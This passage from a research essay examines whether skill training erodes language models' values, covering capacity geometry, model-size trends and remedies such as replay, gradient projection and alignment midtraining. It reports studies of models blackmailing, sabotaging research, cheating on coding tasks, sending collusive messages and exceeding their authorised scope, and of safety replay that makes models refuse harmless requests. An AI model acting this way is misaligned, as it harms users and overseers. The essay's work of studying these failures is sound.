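| Training after the compassion stage | Compassion score |
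|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, coding | 65.2% |
| Supervised, helpfulness | 35.7% |
| RL, coding | 30.3% |
| RL, helpfulness | 15.4% |

Supervised training on code did no detectable harm. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training did more damage because helpfulness shares more internal features with compassion than coding does, but they didn't look inside the models to check. The copy given supervised helpfulness training also fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, so it may have become worse at answering questions in general.

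RL on code halved the compassion score. The training produced only 4,500 scored answers, far too little information to fill an 8-billion-parameter network. A more likely cause is that the reward model used to score the answers didn't reward concern about animals. The coding and helpfulness runs also used different reward models, so a difference between their scores can't be attributed to the subject of the training alone.

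A second, broader test of moral reasoning shows how unreliable such measurements can be. On 67 English questions, the model with supervised coding training beat the one with supervised helpfulness training by 25.5 points in one evaluation but by only 2.8 in another. Seawell and colleagues say the gap disappeared in the multilingual evaluation mainly because of the Hindi answers, but that can't explain why the English gap shrank too. Detecting the loss of a few fine distinctions would require a much more stable test.

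Training can also change a model's values because the new data expresses different ones. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points during fine-tuning on two datasets meant mainly to teach general instruction following. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, which is synthetic, 67% were supportive.

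The models soon picked up these leanings. The probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and by one point with Alpaca. With WildChat, the probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Later preference training on standard datasets usually changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets rarely differ in the values they express. When they made pairs that clearly differed in values, one training method changed the model's stances greatly.

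The models' scores on general tests didn't fall, and a larger network would probably have learned the same leanings from the same data. The study also had no separate mathematics or coding training, so it can't show how learning those skills affects values. Stance is also a coarse measure, because a model that becomes neutral about immigration may have learned either to weigh both sides or to avoid the question.

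### Safety that survived helpfulness training

Helpfulness training doesn't always erode safety. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used 144 simulated tasks in which most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. A careful agent asks for the new dose instead of guessing. Refusing can also do great harm, for example if an agent won't send firefighters to a fire. These tasks therefore require finer judgement than most tests of refusal.

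Plaut trained four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse attempts at half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The original models usually acted too hastily, so he trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness. If $S$ is the safety score, the share of the safety gain that survived is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

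On average, 84% survived. In the opposite order, safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

Plaut tentatively suggests that this is because safety and helpfulness overlap in these tasks. A model trained for safety may already be near a point where small changes can't make it much more helpful, so helpfulness training would change it little. He acknowledges that the helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective.

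The overlap between safety and helpfulness can't be complete, because larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness across all the training runs, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Some attempts in the training data were both safe and helpful, often using a simple strategy such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options. A network of this size could surely store that strategy, so the trade-off probably arose because training didn't find it, rather than because the network lacked capacity.

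Seawell and colleagues also use overlap as an explanation, but for why helpfulness training did so much damage. Both explanations could be right, because the effect of overlap may depend on whether the two aims required the same changes to the shared features. Neither study measured this.

In Plaut's results, the smaller models kept more of the safety gain. The two with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept about 94% on average, while those with 12 and 14 billion kept about 74%. All four came from different families, which could easily explain the difference. The helpfulness training also used the same kind of tasks as the safety training, so it added few new skills that could have competed with safety for capacity.

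### Whether larger models forget less

If new skills crowded values out of small networks, forgetting should usually become milder as networks grow. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this happens, and newer ones still disagree.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models forgot more during fine-tuning, but according to the paper, they generally forget less when trained on very large datasets, as in continued pretraining. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that supervised training improved the new task at the expense of old ones at every model size it tested, although larger models started with better general abilities. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size overall, but small models lost more of their ability to cite sources properly.

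Training settings may matter more than model size. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports severe forgetting at high learning rates, and the same main findings in a model with 14 billion parameters. With better settings, that model learned the new task about as well and forgot little or nothing. The paper concludes that limited capacity alone doesn't explain forgetting. The result supports this conclusion because the better settings reduced forgetting without enlarging the network.

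Most of the loss in that study appeared in tests where the model had to write an answer, including two safety tests and tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. Other tests showed much less damage. Yong and Bach found a similar pattern, which suggests that a multiple-choice test of values could miss much of the change.

Differences in earlier training may help explain the disagreement about size. Marek and colleagues found that heavily trained networks have less spare room, so a large model trained on a lot of text may have no more spare room than a small one trained on little. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the severity of forgetting depended on the model's design and the quality of its pretraining. A study that compares sizes without controlling for these differences could find almost any pattern.

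Most of these experiments also use short fine-tunes, so they mostly measure overwriting. Model size might affect forgetting differently during mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens of code, but nobody has measured how values change across model sizes in training at that scale.

### What developers' reports can show

Developers train on that scale but rarely publish comparisons between stages of training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that the researchers made by applying only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained models. The finished models had also been through other stages, including RL. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly in moral dilemmas, in refusing harmful and harmless requests, and in how often they cheated on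 a programming task.

This is some evidence that a commercial model can go through RL without much change in its measured values. But the finished products may have had further safety training that offset any damage, and the tests might not detect a loss of fine distinctions. Both versions also had the skills acquired in pretraining, so comparing them can't show whether those skills had already crowded anything out. Google DeepMind cautions that the finding may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

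In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Skills may have displaced values, but rewarding a model for finishing tasks can also teach it to overstep its instructions, even when the network has spare capacity. A weaker model might also have stayed within its scope only because it didn't know how to leave it.

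Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with an earlier release wouldn't show whether competition for capacity caused a difference in their values, because successive releases usually differ in data, rewards and amount of training, and perhaps in size.

A system card, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5, has the same limitation, since it is a developer's account of how a finished model performed in tests. Good and bad scores would be equally ambiguous. Good scores, for example, could mean that the network had ample room for its values, that Anthropic trained them well, or that the tests were too coarse.

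*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models from several developers and found that a model's success in a simulated business didn't predict how often it sent deceptive, manipulative or collusive messages. The models differed in many ways besides capability, so those differences could have hidden an effect of capacity.

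### The experiment that is still missing

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied both model size and breadth of skill training in one experiment while measuring the nuance of a model's values. Cho and colleagues compared two model sizes, but they trained both only on mathematics and counted harmful answers rather than measuring nuance. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes but trained only one skill. Seawell and colleagues had the most suitable measure of values, but they used one model size and small amounts of training.

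Their compassion training could be used to test how model size and the breadth of later training affect values. Experimenters could apply it to several sizes of one model family, then train copies of each on anything from a few thousand coding examples to billions of tokens covering many skills. Copies without the compassion training would show how much of each compassion score came from general ability.

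## Whether model size grows faster than the number of skills

Developers add skills as they enlarge their models, so a shortage of capacity could be easing or getting worse. Doubling a network's parameters roughly doubles the number of facts it can store, but it widens the internal state much less, and sometimes not at all. So whether models are outgrowing their skills depends on whether values mainly need storage or their own directions in the internal state.

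### How far a value overlaps with skills

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats the conflict between safety and skills as a problem in geometry. Suppose a model's internal state has width $d$, and shifting it along a direction $v$ makes the model act more strongly on some value. Each skill also has a direction, the one in which a small shift would improve that skill fastest. Together the skill directions span a space $C$, and a shift at right angles to $C$ leaves every skill unchanged. Young defines the alignment tax rate as the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies inside $C$:

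$$\tau = \lVert P_C\,v\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ has length one and $P_C$ projects it onto $C$. If the model had a single skill, at 60 degrees to the value, the projection would have length 0.5 and the tax rate would be 0.25.

That doesn't mean the model loses a quarter of its skill. Suppose training can shift the internal state by at most $B$, because a penalty stops the model from drifting too far. To leave every skill unchanged, the shift must use only the part of $v$ outside $C$, whose length is $\sqrt{1-\tau}$. The largest improvement in the value that costs no skill anything is therefore

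$$\Delta_{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

At a tax rate of 0.25, this is still 87% of what training could achieve if it ignored the skills.

Squaring also hides whether an overlap helps or hurts. Young's equations allow for a negative tax, in which improving a skill also strengthens the value. So a high rate shows that skills and values are hard to change separately, but they could be improving together.

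### Three ways skills can grow

Young splits the tax rate into two parts. One comes from the data and remains no matter how wide the network is, so it isn't capacity competition. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a model of what the reader believes, so Young suggests that their directions may overlap in any network.

The other part comes from packing unrelated skills into a limited number of dimensions. If an unrelated skill points in a random direction, its average squared overlap with $v$ is $1/d$, because the squared components of $v$ along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one. With $m$ unrelated skills, the average tax rate is approximately

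$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m}{d}$$

where $\tau_0$ is the part fixed by the data.

Now suppose the number of unrelated skills grows with width as $m = k\,d^{\beta}$, where $k$ is a constant. The packing part is then

$$\frac{m}{d} = k\,d^{\beta-1}$$

If the number of skills is fixed, $\beta$ is 0 and the packing part shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. If skills grow more slowly than width, $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and the packing part still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. If skills grow in proportion to width, $\beta$ is 1 and the packing part stays at $k$, so enlarging the network doesn't reduce it.

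| Unrelated skills | Width | Packing part | Improvement in the value at no cost to skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.24 | 87% of the maximum |
| 1,000 | 16,384 | 0.06 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 16,384 | 0.12 | 94% |
| 4,000 | 16,384 | 0.24 | 87% |

The last column assumes that $\tau_0$ is zero. A single skill with a built-in overlap of 0.3 would add about 0.09 to the tax rate in every row. In the wide network with 1,000 skills, that one skill would add more than all the accidental overlaps combined.

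### How much of this applies to real models

Young's general theorem requires the number of skills, multiplied by the largest accidental overlap, to be less than one. At width 4,096 the largest overlap would be roughly 0.045, so the condition allows only about 22 skills. The figures in the table don't depend on this condition if all the directions are random. A thousand random directions span 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so on average about 24% of a random value direction's squared length lies within their span.

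The $1/d$ rule assumes that directions are random, although real networks learn them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer some support for the rule in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They examined the layer that turns the internal state into word predictions in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the directions for different tokens fell roughly as $1/d$. But tokens aren't skills or values, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement for those.

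Their toy networks also suggest that average overlap can understate the overlap of rare features. The most frequent features overlapped little with one another, and the rest overlapped more. At width $d$, about $d^2/2$ features could belong to the low-overlap group, which is about 8 million at width 4,096 and 134 million at width 16,384. A fine moral distinction that rarely comes up might fall outside this group and overlap with other features more than Young's formula implies. But a fourfold increase in width makes room for 16 times as many low-overlap features, which is much better than Young's case of proportional growth would suggest.

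Young acknowledges other limits. The theory treats the value as one direction or a few, but distinguishing a chemistry homework question from an attempt to make something dangerous may require more directions. The theory also covers only small shifts and uses one average shift for all inputs. A real network can shift its state differently when writing code than when comforting someone, which should reduce the conflict except in tasks that need both the skill and the value.

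Young proposes plotting the tax for each task against width. Where the tax falls as width grows, the overlap was accidental, and where it levels off, the overlap comes from the data. This test would be hard to run one skill at a time, because the average accidental overlap at width 4,096 is only about 0.0002. Experimenters would have to measure hundreds of skills together to see it shrink.

### From the cost to skills to the harm to values

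Young calculates how training that strengthens a value affects skills, whereas the worry about capacity competition concerns how skill training affects values. Overlap is symmetric, so one can estimate that effect with the same geometry, but this requires an extra assumption about how training changes the network.

Suppose training shifts the internal state by an amount $b$ along each of $m$ unrelated skill directions $c_i$. The value then changes by

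$$b\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle v, c_i\rangle$$

Each term is as likely to be positive as negative, and its average square is $1/d$, so the typical size of the total is $b\sqrt{m/d}$. For 1,000 skills, that is $0.49b$ at width 4,096 and $0.25b$ at width 16,384. In the narrower network, a value would therefore drift about half as much as one skill moved, and in the wider one about a quarter as much.

The drift is as likely to strengthen a value as to weaken it, so it wouldn't lower every value score, but it could still damage nuance. If a hundred fine distinctions each drifted at random, some would get too much weight and others too little, even though their average strength stayed the same, and a reward for solving coding problems wouldn't correct these errors.

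By the same geometry, at a tax rate of 0.24, a correction that repaired the drift and left all the skills unchanged would need to be only 15% larger than one that ignored the skills. So even in the narrower network, a developer could repair this kind of drift without sacrificing the skills.

### Why width is expensive

The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly proportional to $d^2\ell$, where $d$ is its width and $\ell$ is its number of layers, or depth. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width, so a network four times as wide has about 64 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues estimate an exponent of 2.52 instead of 3 for the Chinchilla models, which gives about 33 times as many. A 7-billion-parameter model of width 4,096 would therefore need about 230 to 450 billion parameters to reach a width of 16,384.

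A larger model may also be barely wider than a smaller one. Liu and colleagues observe that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth. Developers can also add experts to a mixture-of-experts model, which raises its parameter count without widening its internal state. Both changes add storage without reducing the packing part of Young's tax.

If a developer makes a network four times as wide and teaches it four times as many skills, the overlap between values and skills stays the same. But storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the network has 8 to 16 times as much storage for each skill. Whether capacity has grown faster than the number of skills therefore depends on whether it is measured by overlap or by storage.

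The measures disagree just as much about how far a network must grow when the number of skills doubles.

| Measure of capacity | What twice as many skills require | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a value direction | Twice the width | 5.7 to 8 times |
| Storage, if skills fill it and share nothing | Twice the stored bits | 2 times |
| The size rule fitted to languages | 1.66 times the total data | 1.18 times |
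| Features that are rarely active together | A few more dimensions | Very slight |

The overlap measure is probably too pessimistic for most skills, because it requires one average shift to leave all of them unchanged at once. The language rule is probably too optimistic, because coding and mathematics share less with moral judgement than French shares with German. The rule is also based on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, and extending it far beyond that range gives the implausible result that a model ten times as large could learn more than ten thousand times as many skills.

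Storage capacity seems to be the best guide to whether a model can keep rare moral distinctions, and the overlap between skills and values seems to be the best guide to whether skill training will disturb the distinctions it already has. Even if a model has ample storage for its values, learning new skills could keep shifting them.

### Open models have grown, but unevenly

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has compiled the sizes and training data of many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and a few others such as Chinchilla. The table shows some of these models. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters process any one token.

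| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens per total parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 39 | 39 |
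| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 670 billion | 37 billion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 438 | 438 |

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla research recommended. The load on each parameter therefore seems to be growing rapidly.

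In total parameters, however, the largest mixture-of-experts models have grown slightly faster than their training data. Kimi K2, for example, had about 14 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and 11 times as much training text. Total parameters are probably a better measure of storage capacity than active parameters, because they better predict factual knowledge.

The threshold that Gu and colleagues found for rare facts can be used to estimate roughly what this means for values. If the amount of text about some moral distinction stayed the same while all other text grew elevenfold, the distinction would be 11 times rarer in the training data. But by their theory and measurements, a model 14 times as large should be able to learn facts 21 to 30 times rarer. On this estimate, Kimi K2 would be more likely than Chinchilla to learn the distinction, even though it had far more other material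 to learn.

The Llama models show the opposite case, since Llama 3 70B trained on 7.5 times as much text as Llama 2 70B but was no larger. If the amount of text about the distinction hadn't grown, that text would have become 7.5 times rarer, while the threshold would have stayed the same. The actual drop in frequency would be smaller, because much of the added text presumably had some moral content. These estimates also extrapolate from a formula that Gu and colleagues tested on much smaller networks, and they rely on the assumption that moral distinctions behave like separate facts.

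Heavy training could also leave less room for later skills. Of Marek and colleagues' two networks, the one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had less spare room than the one trained on 20. Counting total parameters, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have ratios close to that of the lightly trained network. EXAONE 4.0 32B has a much higher ratio than these, but still far below that of the heavily trained network. Developers who put small and mid-size dense models through long mid-training therefore have more reason to worry about capacity than those who build the largest mixture-of-experts models.

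### One new release, measured three ways

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes a single October 2026 model for following instructions, reasoning and agent work, with native fluency in more than 160 languages. Gerke's *Large 4* reports that the model has about one trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion were active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

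The total parameter count therefore grew by about 48% in ten months, and the active count by about 20%. The new model has storage for about 48% more skills of the same size. The language rule allows about five times as many skills, provided the training data more than tripled. Young's measure allows only 14% to 17% more without increasing the overlap, and only if the model's width grew in step with its total parameters. It allows no increase if the extra parameters are mostly additional experts.

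Nobody can say which of these limits the new skills exceed, because there is no agreed way to count skills. Test scores are a poor substitute for a count. Gerke reports Mistral's claim that the success rate on AutomationBench, a test of agent tasks, rose from 6.3% with the previous model to 59.9%. That increase could reflect one skill that became reliable or dozens of new ones.

The number of RL tasks is also a poor measure of the number of skills, since ten thousand school mathematics problems may exercise only a few skills, while twenty tasks from different professions may exercise twenty. There also appears to be no public record of how many distinct RL tasks developers use each year, as there is for training tokens.

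Growth in the number of pass-or-fail tasks hardly affects storage, since even a billion episodes would take up at most 0.05% of a trillion-parameter model's storage capacity. Overlap depends on how many unrelated directions the tasks add, and more problems of the same kind might add none.

Each skill may also need less space over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two percentage points a month, while scores on obscure facts barely changed. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science that depends heavily on reasoning. A model can therefore gain skills without growing, and without necessarily having less room for anything else.

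Moral judgement could follow either pattern, depending on how much of it a model can derive from general principles.

### What can be inferred about closed models

Developers of the leading closed models don't disclose how many parameters they have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries to estimate the numbers from how many obscure facts each model knows. It fitted a line to the results of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

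$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10}N + c$$

where $A$ is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, $N$ is its parameter count in billions and $c$ is a constant. A tenfold increase in size therefore goes with about 16 more percentage points. Turning the formula round gives an estimated size for any score.

| Model | Correct answers | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
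| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |

These ranges are too wide to establish a trend. GPT-5.5 might be twice as large as GPT-4.1, or the same size.

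Small changes in behaviour also have large effects on the estimates. A change of five percentage points in a model's test score is enough to double or halve its estimated size, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The estimates for recent Claude Opus models, without extended reasoning, fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 0.24 trillion for version 4.8. The paper attributes this to more frequent refusals and cautions against concluding that the models shrank. GPT-4.1, by contrast, almost never refused. It guessed at facts it hadn't learned, which may have raised its estimate slightly.

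The method is weakest for the largest models. The line is fitted to only two model sizes near or above a trillion parameters (about 1 and 1.6 trillion), so an estimate of 4.7 trillion is an extrapolation. Changing the penalty for wrong answers moves some estimates by a factor of two or three. The paper's one author also had a coding agent run the experiments and write the text, though the revised version corrected faults that outside readers found in an earlier one.

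Even so, most of the estimates suggest that leading closed models have at least several hundred billion parameters. A million moral distinctions of 50 bits each would take up only 0.0025% of the storage capacity of a one-trillion-parameter model, though more useful material could still crowd out the rare distinctions.

The probes can't show how wide these models are, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how much values and skills overlap. A model with three trillion parameters might be much wider than one with a trillion, or it might have the same width and three times as many experts. Outsiders also don't know how much of a closed model's training goes to coding, agent work or conduct. A developer knows both the width and the training mixture, and could measure the overlap directly in its own models.

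## What to change when training weakens a model's values

A developer can try to repair a model's values before knowing why they got worse. The four causes respond to different remedies, so a repair that works is also evidence about the cause. Changes to the training data are cheap, so it makes sense to try them first and a larger network last.

### Restoring the share of value data

If new skill data replaced value data within a fixed training budget, the developer can put the value examples back. If the skill data was added on top, the amount of value data is unchanged but its share has fallen, so the developer has to write more examples, or repeat or rephrase the old ones. If the share has dropped from 2% to 1%, doubling the value data restores it and makes training only about 1% longer.

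The content of training examples can matter more than their number. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied invented scenarios that tempted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail people or sabotage research. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included more of the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios.

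The main risk is that the model learns the added cases without learning the distinction behind them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer should suspect this problem if scores rise on cases that resemble the added training data but not on new pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant detail.

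Restoring the values by raising their share of the training data doesn't prove that dilution weakened them, because a higher share can also make a rare distinction common enough for a small network to learn.

### Replaying values during skill training

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into later training, which protects against overwriting. Developers of open models rarely publish their safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model generate its own by writing safety-related requests and answering them. A second model flagged unsafe answers for revision. The resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

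Across five tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to an average of 6.28% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.58% with replay. Mistral's rate fell from 45.5% to 13.7%. Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral lost nine points on a test of pronouns and four on medical questions. Replaying the wrong data can also increase harmful answers. Llama 3's rate rose to 31.6% when Fang and colleagues used a public safety dataset instead.

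Replay can also make a model's values less precise. Fang and colleagues cite Llama 3's offer to help a user describe a murder scene for a crime novel as an example of a potentially hazardous answer. If the developer replaces answers like that with refusals, replay will teach the model to refuse novelists' requests, and the rate of harmful answers will still fall.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this side effect. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, mixing 500 replay examples into each task's 5,000. Their training loss was

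$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the model's error in reproducing the supplied answers to the replayed requests. $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how far its scores for each possible next token have moved from those of the original model. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero switches off one kind of replay.

With supplied answers alone, Mistral gave harmful answers 51.1 points less often than the original model, but it refused harmless requests that look dangerous 53.4 points more often, even though 150 of the 500 replay examples showed the model helping with a harmless request. Matching the original model's predictions had much smaller effects, lowering harmful answers by 5.4 points and raising mistaken refusals by 5.1. Using both methods led to fewer mistaken refusals than supplied answers alone and had little effect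 on task scores.

Matching the earlier model seems better when that model already drew the distinctions the developer wants to keep, but it also preserves that model's faults. The warning sign for replay with supplied answers is that the model refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Adding more examples may make this worse, since *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless queries.

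Training values last prevents later skill training from overwriting them, but the final stage can damage the skills instead. In one case, reasoning scores fell 31 points after training on blunt refusals. The final stage also restores only what its examples cover. If the model refuses again but doesn't make the distinctions it used to make, the final stage was probably too narrow.

### Teaching values before the skills

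Developers can also put value data into pretraining or mid-training, hoping it will shape everything the model learns later. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training text. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which nobody had written matching documents.

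Much of the benefit of adding the documents remained after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by an average of two to four points.

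That later training didn't include RL on reasoning or agent tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect survives reasoning training. It used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised training and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

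The copies still differed in the expected order on two-option questions. On more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document usually led to similar scores, and on agent tasks all three copies scored about the same on average. Reasoning training doesn't seem to have simply destroyed good values, because scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during RL. The documents may never have had much effect outside situations like those they described.

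Kutasov and colleagues had a better result with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the gains from constitutional documents lasted through RL. That RL was aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would last through long training on code.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a fair-dealing charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.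 A small amount of contrary training can undo this effect.

Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut that figure to 13%. A shortage of capacity can't explain such a large change from so little data. In conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only asked about it would have missed the failure. Developers can look for this kind of failure by comparing what a model says about a value with how it acts.

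Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on the charter beforehand raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. These gains only modestly support the hope that early training will preserve distinctions that later examples omit. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect, but it received at most 50 million tokens, so its small size may not be the reason.

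Early training data about values seems most useful when more value training follows it. Anthropic found that mid-training on 41 million tokens about a model's intended values, followed by alignment fine-tuning, reduced agents' misbehaviour more than fine-tuning alone. This held for every amount of fine-tuning data Anthropic tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

### Keeping updates away from protected directions

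When skills and values require opposite changes at the same training step, the developer can modify the update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, a February 2026 paper, does this with orthogonal gradient projection. The paper uses the method to protect skills during safety training, but the same mathematics applies to protecting values during skills training.

The method first computes gradients on small sets of examples of the abilities to protect. In the main experiments there were two sets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples in each were enough. It converts these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies along those directions:

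$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

A small enough step along $\tilde g$ leaves the error on the protected examples almost unchanged. Because the protected directions shift as the network changes, the method recomputes them every few steps. Unlike gradient surgery, it removes the overlap even when the two aims do not conflict, so it can discard changes that would have helped both.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after supervised safety training followed by preference training. Higher scores are better.

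| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Hard factual questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| With general data replayed | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| Merged with the original | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |

Projection recovered nearly all the lost instruction following, although general knowledge fell slightly further. It also worked in a model with only half a billion parameters. Supervised safety training had reduced that model's instruction-following score from 22.6 to 17.2, and projection raised it to 23.8, so even this small network had room for both the safety training and instruction following.

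Projection and replay both require extra computation. In one comparison, supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes without either, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

Projection protects only what its examples cover. When the researchers protected helpfulness alone, the score on hard factual questions was 1.9, compared with 3.4 when they also protected truthfulness. To preserve nuanced values, a developer would therefore need examples of fine distinctions as well as refusals. The directions can also become outdated. When the researchers never recomputed them, the factual score was only 1.5, about the same as without projection. The warning sign of either problem is an ability that declines even though projection is running.

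Protecting values this way might be harder than protecting skills. When a model has already learned examples well, their gradients can fail to reveal later damage, as happened in Ding and colleagues' experiments. If values weaken while the measured gradients barely conflict, replay is probably a better remedy.

### Adding capacity and combining specialists

A larger network directly addresses a shortage of capacity, but it costs more to train and run. This remedy has failed if the larger model's values weaken as much as the smaller one's, when each is compared with a model of the same size that lacks the new skills. Adding layers or experts might also fail if the problem is overlap between features.

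Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to put each skill in its own adapter or group of experts and leave the original parameters alone. This adds storage, but the developer can switch an adapter off when it isn't needed. However, an agent still needs its values while its coding adapter is on. If value scores are good with the adapter off and poor with it on, the separation hasn't solved the problem. Adapters don't reliably protect other abilities either. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, two stages of safety training left Qwen's instruction-following score at 29.4 when they trained an adapter, compared with 51.9 when the same stages trained the whole network.

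Developers can also train specialists separately and merge their parameters. The merged network is no larger than each specialist, so merging can't fix a true shortage of capacity, but it can help test for one. If the merged network keeps both the skills and the fine distinctions, a network of that size has room for them.

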